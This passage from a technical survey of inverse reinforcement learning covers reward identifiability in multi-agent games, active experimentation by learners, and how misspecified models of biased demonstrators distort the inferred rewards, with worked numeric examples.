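|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts stag, partner hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hunts hare, partner hunts stag | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without randomness | Both stag, both hare | Both stag | Both stag, one of each |

In the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. In the second, the hunters do badly if they both choose hare, so they partly need to avoid making the same choice. If the partner switches to hare, a learner using either alternative will hunt stag alone and get nothing, when it could have got 1 by hunting hare.

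With a single agent, all optimal policies have the same value, but different equilibria of a game can have very different values. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest keeping only the rewards under which every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium. But the learner would have to know all those equilibria to apply this test, and even finding one can be impractical in general-sum games.

They therefore turn to players whose choices are noisy, as in a quantal response equilibrium. If player 1 chooses action a with probability μ(a) and player 2 chooses b with probability ν(b), then in a game with one move

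Σ_b ν(b) R(a, b) = (1/β) log μ(a) + c

where c is the same for all of player 1's actions. (The equation holds even if the game has several such equilibria.) The left-hand side is the average reward for action a against the other player's current policy. Observed play determines this average, up to the constant, but not the individual rewards that go into it.

In the Stag Hunt, let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage when the partner hunts hare. The true values are 1 and −1. In one equilibrium with β = 3, both hunters choose stag 93% of the time, which tells the learner that

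0.93x + 0.07y = 0.86

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0.86 and y = 0.86, which would make stag the better choice in every case.

The learner can recover both x and y if the hunters have the same payoffs but different levels of noise, as in Freihaut and Ramponi's example. If one hunter has β = 2 and the other β = 4, they can settle into hunting stag about 86% and 94.5% of the time, respectively. Because their partners behave differently, the learner gets two different equations, whose only solution is x = 1 and y = −1. It still can't determine what each outcome is worth, only how much better one action is than the other.

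Knowing that a game is zero-sum doesn't generally remove the ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi find one exception. When the reward is the sum of a term for player 1's action and a term for player 2's, the learner can recover player 1's term up to a constant. But in a one-move game of this kind, neither player's best action depends on what the other does, so there is no strategic interaction to learn about.

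### Counting the equations

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives an exact test for whether behaviour in a zero-sum game uniquely determines the payoffs. The test assumes the players are in a quantal response equilibrium and that payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. If player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, comparing each action with that player's first action gives m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. The weights are unique exactly when d of these equations are independent, which is called the *rank condition*.

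A two-by-two game with four unknown payoffs always fails, because it gives only two equations. But a game with enough equations can fail too. Suppose the learner knows the rules of the ranger and poacher's game but not the values N and S of the northern and southern sites. If the ranger guards the north with probability g and the poacher goes there with probability q, the two equations are

N(1 − g) − Sg = (1/β) ln(q/(1 − q))

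Nq − S(1 − q) = (1/β) ln(g/(1 − g))

With true values of 4 and 2 and β = 1, the ranger guards the north 69% of the time and the poacher goes there 47% of the time. The two equations are then independent, and a learner given β recovers both values.

Now suppose the sites are equally valuable. Both players divide their time evenly, and both equations reduce to N = S. The players would behave the same way whether each site was worth 1 or 100, so the learner cannot find out how valuable the sites are.

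Very careful players cause a similar problem. As β grows, play in the original game approaches the Nash equilibrium, where both equations reduce to N = 2S. The learner can then find the ratio of the values but not their size.

When the rank condition fails, the method in *Decoding Rewards* returns a set of payoffs that contains every feasible one with high probability. With more observations, this set shrinks towards the true feasible set rather than to a single point, and its error falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is now the number of observed rounds. In a game with several steps, the reward at one step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one, because the value of an action includes later rewards.

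### A leader who experiments

A learner that is one of the players can change what it observes, which Bergerault and colleagues study in repeated leader–follower games. The leader only needs to know enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy for itself, not the exact reward. They call this *strategic identifiability*.

They first prove that watching the follower respond to one fixed policy may not be enough to determine the follower's reward. Suppose a ranger patrols by car or on foot and wants the poacher to use the east gate, which has a camera. One kind of poacher values the east gate 0.5 more than the west gate when the ranger drives and 0.5 less when the ranger walks. The other kind has the opposite preferences. The table shows how often each kind uses the east gate if β = 5.

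| Ranger's policy | First kind of poacher | Second kind of poacher |
|---|---|---|
| Drives half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always drives | 92% | 8% |
| Always walks | 8% | 92% |

If the ranger always divides her time equally, she can watch for years without learning which kind of poacher she faces. If she then guesses wrong, the camera records 8% of visits instead of 92%. But if she commits to driving and sees the poacher use the east gate once, the odds that the poacher is the first kind rather than the second rise by a factor of about 12.

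Bergerault and colleagues show that if the leader observes the follower while playing only a single policy, then whichever policy it plays, there is a pair of follower rewards that it can't tell apart. The leader's best policy is different for each. If the leader's own reward runs from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee, with a probability above one half, a Stackelberg sub-optimality below about 0.08 when β = 1 or about 0.16 when β = 5, however many observations it uses.

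Their algorithm chooses informative policies instead:

1. Start with a set of policies, chosen in advance, that together reveal every part of the follower's reward that can affect its behaviour.
2. Find the feature weights that make all the follower's responses so far most probable.
3. Calculate how much each possible leader policy would reveal about the weights that are still uncertain. A policy reveals more if a small change in those weights would noticeably change the follower's response.
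4. Commit to the most informative policy, observe the follower's response, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, choose the leader policy that is best for the estimated weights.

After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, the sub-optimality is, with high probability, at most of order

R_max × d/√K

where d is the number of features, R_max is the leader's largest possible reward, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors and the effects of β and the size of the weights. Bergerault and colleagues also prove a lower limit for every possible method. With at least 32 features and 4d rounds, there is a game in which the average sub-optimality is at least

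(1/44) × R_max × √(d/K)

for one of the possible follower rewards. Both limits halve when K is four times as large, so no method can improve on this rate. The upper limit grows faster with the number of features, and with 100 features this difference amounts to a factor of 10. Bergerault and colleagues state that the algorithm's average sub-optimality matches the lower limit in d as well, but averaging their high-probability bound gives only d/√K again.

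The theorem also requires a long first step, whose length grows exponentially with β and the size of the weights. In their main experiment, this step would take roughly 100,000 rounds, even before including constants and logarithms. They used either 50 rounds or none, and found that the choice made little difference.

### The anti-poaching experiment

This experiment simulated Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark built from recorded elephant movements. The simulation represented the park as a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible squares. The ranger chose among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each. The poacher, whose β was about 2.2, chose one of the 23 squares. The poacher's reward depended on the value of the animals in the square, how much of the patrol covered it, and the product of the two, with true weights of 1, 0 and −2/3 respectively. Each method observed up to 1,600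 poacher actions, and the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times.

They compared the active learner with two that chose patrols at random, one only at the start and the other every round. Three other methods learned from the poacher's responses to an equilibrium patrol, which in practice would require solving the game first. One of these also used the ranger's actions, so it had twice as much data.

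The active learner matched or beat all of them at the original task, although the best method that watched an equilibrium patrol came close. The active learner's advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the ranger ten new objectives, such as protecting particular squares, without allowing more observations. The results are in charts, without a table of values.

The experiment mainly tests how quickly the methods learn. With three unknown weights and 23 poacher actions, a single patrol policy gives 22 equations, which is probably enough to determine the weights. So the fixed-policy methods didn't face the permanent ambiguity described in the theorem. The simulated poacher also followed the assumed model exactly, and the learner was given β.

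A smaller test shows more directly the benefit of experimenting. Only one of the leader's actions affected the follower, while every other action earned the leader 0.75 and revealed nothing. The informative action was also the best, because with β = 2 the follower responded favourably 88% of the time. The active learner discovered this quickly. The random learners were much slower, and fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

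### Changing the environment instead

With a single demonstrator, the learner can vary the environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where an entropy-maximising expert demonstrates, aiming to infer a reward that also works under different transition probabilities.

They assume that a reward depends on the state and action but not on where the action leads. This rules out the earlier trick with the sticking gate, because going on from the bridge earns the same reward whether or not the gate opens. Shaping is still a problem. In the earlier example with a potential of 5 at the bridge, a reward that fits the behaviour gives the courier 4.5 for taking the bridge path and 5 less for each action at the bridge.

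Suppose a flood diverts the bridge path so that it loops back to the fork. Under the true reward, the loop earns nothing and the courier does best to cross the field. Under the shaped reward, each loop earns 4.5, and looping forever is worth 45. A few demonstrations after the flood would show which reward was wrong. Earlier work proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

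Demonstrations are usually more expensive than changes to a simulator or a laboratory set-up, so Villin and colleagues look for the most informative environments. Their learner first cycles through every available environment to get a reliable estimate. It then repeatedly selects the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and collects a demonstration there.

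They prove that the largest loss in any of these environments falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. More environments lengthen the first phase but don't affect this rate. The rate is faster than Bergerault and colleagues' 1/√K partly because the learner here has the same objective as the expert. A policy that is nearly right for that objective loses very little, so halving the error in the reward cuts the loss to about a quarter. A leader in a game has its own objective, and the bound on its loss falls only in proportion to the error in the follower's reward.

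In a new environment, the loss has a second part that more demonstrations can't reduce. It comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but didn't affect the expert's behaviour in any available environment.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments. The table shows 100 times the worst loss in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training environments differed by a similar amount, while in the "mixed" sets some were near-duplicates and others were distinct from the rest.

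| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed from each other about equally, most of the improvement came from using several of them, and choosing among them added little. The choice mattered much more in the mixed sets, because cycling through the environments wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. The version without the first phase did best in both cases, even though the proof doesn't cover it.

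In a second test with 100 mazes, active learning from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good.

These results assume that the expert follows the model with a known level of noise. If the expert departs from the model, for example because the learner has assumed the wrong β, the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the expert's own loss. A slightly suboptimal expert therefore adds only a small error to the bound.

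### Keeping every reward that fits

When several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, a method that returns only one needs a rule for choosing it. *Decoding Rewards* suggests the solution with the smallest weights. If the ranger and poacher divide their time evenly between two sites, the feasible values are all the pairs with N = S, and the smallest is zero for both. A ranger who accepted this answer would conclude that there was nothing to protect and, if patrols cost anything, would stop them.

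A Bayesian learner keeps the whole set, so its posterior shows that the sites have the same value but leaves that value uncertain. It can then search for a policy that does well across the set, as Martin and Sandholm's learner does, or for an observation that would narrow the set, such as how often the poacher chooses a third site whose value is already known.

Without such an observation, the choice among the rewards in the set depends on the prior. They all give the observed behaviour the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. A ranger who starts out 80% sure that the poacher is of the first kind, and always divides her time between driving and walking, will still be 80% sure after ten thousand days. Choosing the smallest weights also amounts to using a prior centred on zero.

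The prior can also determine whether the learner ever collects the evidence it needs. In the game with one informative action, suppose the leader thinks the follower either responds favourably 88% of the time or chooses at random. If the leader considers these equally likely, the informative action is worth 0.69 on average, less than the safe 0.75. A leader that considers only the current round will take a safe action, learn nothing, and make the same choice in every later round. If it starts out 80% confident in the favourable response, the average is 0.80, so it tries the informative action and learns. A leader that plans ahead can choose the informative action even at equal odds, because the loss from a few rounds at 0.69 is small compared with the possible gain from earning 0.88 instead of 0.75 for the rest of a long game.

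## How much harm does a wrong model of the demonstrator do?

Suppose lunch at a vegetarian cafe is worth 10 to a woman and a donut is worth 4. The short route to the cafe takes five steps and passes a donut shop after three. A longer route avoids the shop but takes seven steps. She multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d), which is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*.

| Where she is | Donut | Cafe by the short route | Cafe by the long route |
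|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 4 | 3.33 | Not applicable |

At the start, the cafe by the short route looks best, so she sets off that way. At the shop door, the donut looks better, and she goes in. Exponential discounting, which IRL normally assumes, can't produce this reversal, because each step closer multiplies both values by the same number. A learner that assumes she is consistent and that she doesn't discount lunch will infer that she values the donut more than the cafe. If it then orders her lunch, she gets 4 a day instead of 10.

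*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) calls such a person *naive*, because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A *sophisticated* person foresees that the short route will end in a donut, worth 1 to her now, so she takes the long route, worth 1.25.

Their Bayesian learner considers both types as well as consistent agents, and infers the agent's type along with its rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise. In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and once took a detour to the cafe. A learner that assumed time-consistent agents inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. Their learner assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the cafe.

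Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. The agent was fictional and had no true preference, so the test shows only that the learner reasons somewhat as people do.

Allowing for temptation also adds ambiguity. An agent who takes the long route may be avoiding donuts or walking to a noodle shop without knowing it is closed. When people knew nothing else about the agent, they explained its path by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation.

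### Why simplicity can't separate reward from irrationality

Evans and colleagues' learner could attribute choices to temptation because they had given it a short list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner without such a list. They describe a demonstrator as a reward plus a *planner*, which can be any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

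Here are four explanations of a courier who always delivers by the bridge:

| Courier | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the best plan | 10 for delivery, −4 for mud |
| Perverse | Picks the worst plan | −10 for delivery, 4 for mud |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and delivers by the bridge | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else |

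Watching the courier in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever the courier does there. This differs from the ambiguity in the previous section, which new environments can reduce if the learner knows how the demonstrator plans.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

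1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also generates it, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into the indifferent or greedy courier, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Two minus signs turn the rational courier into the perverse one, so these two are about equally simple.

Simplicity therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer a person's true reward to its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a real person is more complex than the indifferent and greedy explanations, because it would have to include a lot of detail about biases. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices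 are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

This part of the argument is less certain than the part about opposite rewards. Both depend on the choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes one character.

A learner with no assumptions about the planner also can't rule out high regret by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward.

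They conclude that learners need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even weak ones help. Assuming that the courier does better than chance by its own standards rules out the perverse and indifferent explanations, but not the greedy one, under which every quirk is a preference and the woman at the shop door simply wanted a donut.

### Learning the bias from known rewards

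A learner can also model how people behave when their rewards are known, then use that model to interpret their behaviour when their rewards are unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner. They then searched for a reward that would make the network reproduce new behaviour.

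Learning the demonstrator's bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network Shah and colleagues used was only an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it. They suggest combining data with existing knowledge of human biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. They tested it on Shah and colleagues' gridworld benchmark, which has six kinds of biased demonstrator and a noisy version of each. The direct method did at least as well as the earlier learned-planner method with all twelve. They suggest that the earlier method lost accuracy because it had to learn a planner and then work backwards through it to infer the reward.

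Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer to it. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation and IRL methods scored 0 or less.

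The network learned to interpret these gestures from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. The next table shows how its performance varied with the amount of data when the demonstrator circled the wrong spot.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Score, reaching a point | Score, moving an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
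| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | Not applicable | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Noise did more harm than consistent error. If a demonstrator always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, a learner that has worked out this pattern can infer exactly where the goal is.

This approach gets round Armstrong and Mindermann's argument by adding information that behaviour doesn't contain. When the rewards are known, behaviour shows how the demonstrator plans. That helps to infer unknown rewards only if the demonstrator plans the same way in both cases. The robot experiments met this condition because programs produced all the behaviour. People may not meet it, because they may make different mistakes in an experiment than in the rest of their lives. A researcher can pay someone for points in a game and treat the points as her reward, but can't label the rewards of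 her everyday activities in a comparable way.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Most IRL methods rely on a behaviour model chosen in advance. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far the demonstrator can depart from that model before a learner with unlimited data recovers the wrong reward. The recovered reward meets their lenient standard if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their strict standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

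| Assumed model | Departures allowed by the lenient standard | Departures allowed by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the model can fail even when it is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but without a simple description | Only a wrong α |

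Skalse and Abate conclude that the Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three, followed by the maximum causal entropy model and then the optimal model.

The two standards can lead to very different results. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a demonstrator takes the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the first action is best, but it also infers that the other two are equally good, because the demonstrator takes them equally often. If the first action becomes unavailable, the learner may pick the one worth 0 instead of the one worth 9.

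The theorem showing tolerance for a wrong β assumes unlimited data. A Bayesian learner that assumes too high a β becomes overconfident, which matters most when data are scarce. The learner must also be free to rescale the whole reward to make up for the wrong β, which it can't do if it already knows what delivery is worth.

The woman who gives in to temptation does not meet even the lenient standard. At the shop door, she most often takes the action that is worse by her own reward, so a Boltzmann learner infers the opposite of her preference. The learner can still infer the right preference from many kinds of careless behavior, but not when a bias makes the wrong action the most common one. A teacher's deliberate detours can cause the same error.

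### Small errors, large consequences

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the error with a STARC distance. Rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders are 1 apart, and almost unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

Nearly opposite rewards can provably produce almost identical behaviour in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between two actions. If their rewards are 0.01 and 0, it takes the first action 50.25% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, it takes the first action 49.75% of the time. A habit that shifts its choices by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the recovered preference.

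In this example, very little reward is at stake. But a careless demonstrator with β = 0.01 would make the same choices if the gap in reward were 1, and the mistake would then matter more. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make the numbers in a reward arbitrarily large without changing behaviour. Two large rewards can therefore still differ only slightly in the part that affects choices.

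This test is demanding because even a learner with the correct model can fail it. Any finite set of demonstrations gives a slightly inaccurate estimate of the policy, and for some pairs of rewards the error will be too large to tell them apart.

The 2024 paper also shows that, under all three standard models, a learner whose discount factor is wrong by any amount can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities.

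Skalse and Abate illustrate the second case with a slippery grid. In a version of their example, a woman believes that a floor is slippery, so that an attempt to move right will take her straight right or along either rightward diagonal with equal probability. Consider two possible rewards:

| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
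| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

Under both rewards, she expects to earn 1 on average by trying to move right, so she goes right. If the floor isn't slippery and the learner assumes that she knows this, it concludes that moving straight right is good, even though that is the worst thing she could do under the second reward.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If the bridge is closed every morning, the courier will always cross the field, and a learner that thinks the bridge is open may infer that the courier prefers the muddy field. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showing that such mistakes about the *choice set* can be catastrophic.

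These theorems are about guarantees, so a model fails if it gives the wrong answer for a single pair of rewards, even one as odd as the pair in the table. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of these failures, as long as the true reward is not excluded. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

### When the error stays in proportion

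Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a bad case. Suppose a learner sees a demonstrator choose 1 from the numbers between 0 and 1, and infers that it prefers high numbers. The demonstrator may actually prefer low numbers but greatly overestimate the value of a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, the assumed and actual policies are almost identical, yet the inferred reward is almost as wrong as possible.

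Hong and colleagues prove that one could construct such a demonstrator for any data set with continuous actions. They consider this demonstrator unlikely in practice, because its bias would have to coincide with exactly the actions the learner happened to record.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a better behaviour model guarantees a smaller limit on the error. If θ is the list of true reward parameters and θ̂ is the learner's estimate, then

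E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(actual policy ‖ assumed policy)]

The KL divergence measures how badly the assumed model predicts the demonstrator's actions, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error itself by about 29%.

The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that even a three-by-three grid can break this rule. In their example, going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best.

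For a learner with the wrong discount factor, they derive a limit on the divergence:

KL ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ and γ′ are the actual and assumed discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. The largest possible squared error in their gridworlds is 9, so unless c is over 100, the formula doesn't rule out any possible error. The evidence that a slightly wrong discount factor does little harm therefore comes more from their experiments than from the formula.

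In both the gridworlds and the Lunar Lander game, small errors in the behaviour model led to small errors in the recovered reward. In the gridworlds, the demonstrator could stop at a safe waypoint or risk falling into lava to reach a better goal, and the learner had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some demonstrators underestimated their chance of slipping, and others cared too much about immediate reward. In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly.

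The last test used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players, then changed the learner's model of the demonstrator in steps from near-optimal play to this human policy. The error in the inferred location fell as the model got closer to the human policy.

Each experiment had only one unknown number, so the learner couldn't fit a complicated reward to the behaviour. This largely explains why the results differ so much from Skalse and Abate's. Suppose the courier has β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. If the mud penalty is the only unknown, the learner infers a penalty of 4.1 instead of 4 from the courier's choices at the fork. A learner that allows any reward can also infer a heavily shaped one, and planning with that reward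 and the correct discount factor can send it across the field, much as in the previous section.

Skalse and Abate also object that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders, as in the example with rewards of 0.01. They add that real data rarely determine a single best reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds. These objections limit the theorem more than the experiments, where the unknown numbers had a clear meaning. But the experiments don't show what would happen if the reward were a large neural network, which has far more freedom to fit a biased demonstrator's mistakes.

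### Irrationality as information

With the right model, a learner can sometimes learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two prizes near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize is larger, so the learner can't infer anything about the prizes from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger prize, so the learner can infer which one it is.

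Suppose the prizes are worth 1 and 4, and anyone who tries for one has a 50% chance of falling in and losing 10 instead. The rational person expects to lose 4.5 by trying for the small prize and 3 by trying for the large one, so she stays away. An optimist who thinks the risk is only 10% expects −0.1 from the small prize and 2.6 from the large one, so she goes for the large one. A learner that models her optimism correctly can infer that the prize she chose is the larger of the two and is worth more than 1.1. If the learner models her as rational instead, it wrongly infers that the prize is worth more than 10.

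The sophisticated person's detour is informative for the same reason. If a consistent person walks straight to the cafe, the learner can infer only that she prefers it to the donut. If someone with the hyperbolic discounting described earlier takes the long route, the learner can infer that the cafe is worth between two and three times as much to her as the donut. If it were worth less, she would settle for the donut, and if it were worth more, she could walk past the donut shop without giving in.

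In both examples, the learner has to know the kind of bias and its strength. Schwarzer and colleagues report that Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that using the wrong model can lead to dramatically incorrect rewards.

### Wrong models of several players

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies directly to games. A planner can be any rule that turns all the players' rewards into their joint behaviour, and reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves that behaviour unchanged.

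Skalse and Abate's general method for testing robustness also applies to games, because it works for any model that assigns one behaviour to each reward. An equilibrium model does this if the equilibrium is unique. If there are several equilibria, one could follow the 2024 paper's treatment of models that allow more than one policy and assume that the players choose among them in some fixed way, which the learner needn't know. But the theorems about optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising behaviour cover only a single agent, so they don't show how much harm it does to assume the wrong kind of equilibrium. That mistake led to large errors in the grid games described earlier.

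The tolerance for a wrong β carries over only partly to the ranger and poacher's game. If both players have β = 1 and the learner assumes β = 2 for both, it infers site values of 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, so the ratio is still right. If the ranger has β = 2 and the poacher has β = 1, but the learner assumes β = 1 for both, it infers values of about 6.5 and 3.0. Rescaling can't correct this error, because the learner has misjudged how careful the players are relative to each other.

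Hong and colleagues' guarantee can fail in the same game. Suppose both players have β = 1, the southern site is worth 2, and the learner sees only the poacher.

| Value of the northern site | Poacher's trips north | Time the ranger guards the north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 23% |
| 1 | 48% | 36% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 48% | 65% |

As the northern site becomes more valuable, the poacher first goes there more often, then less often as the ranger guards it more. Trips south therefore become less likely and then more likely, which violates the log-concavity condition. The learner can't tell from the poacher's trips alone whether the northern site is worth 1 or 3.5, but it could if it also observed the ranger's patrols.
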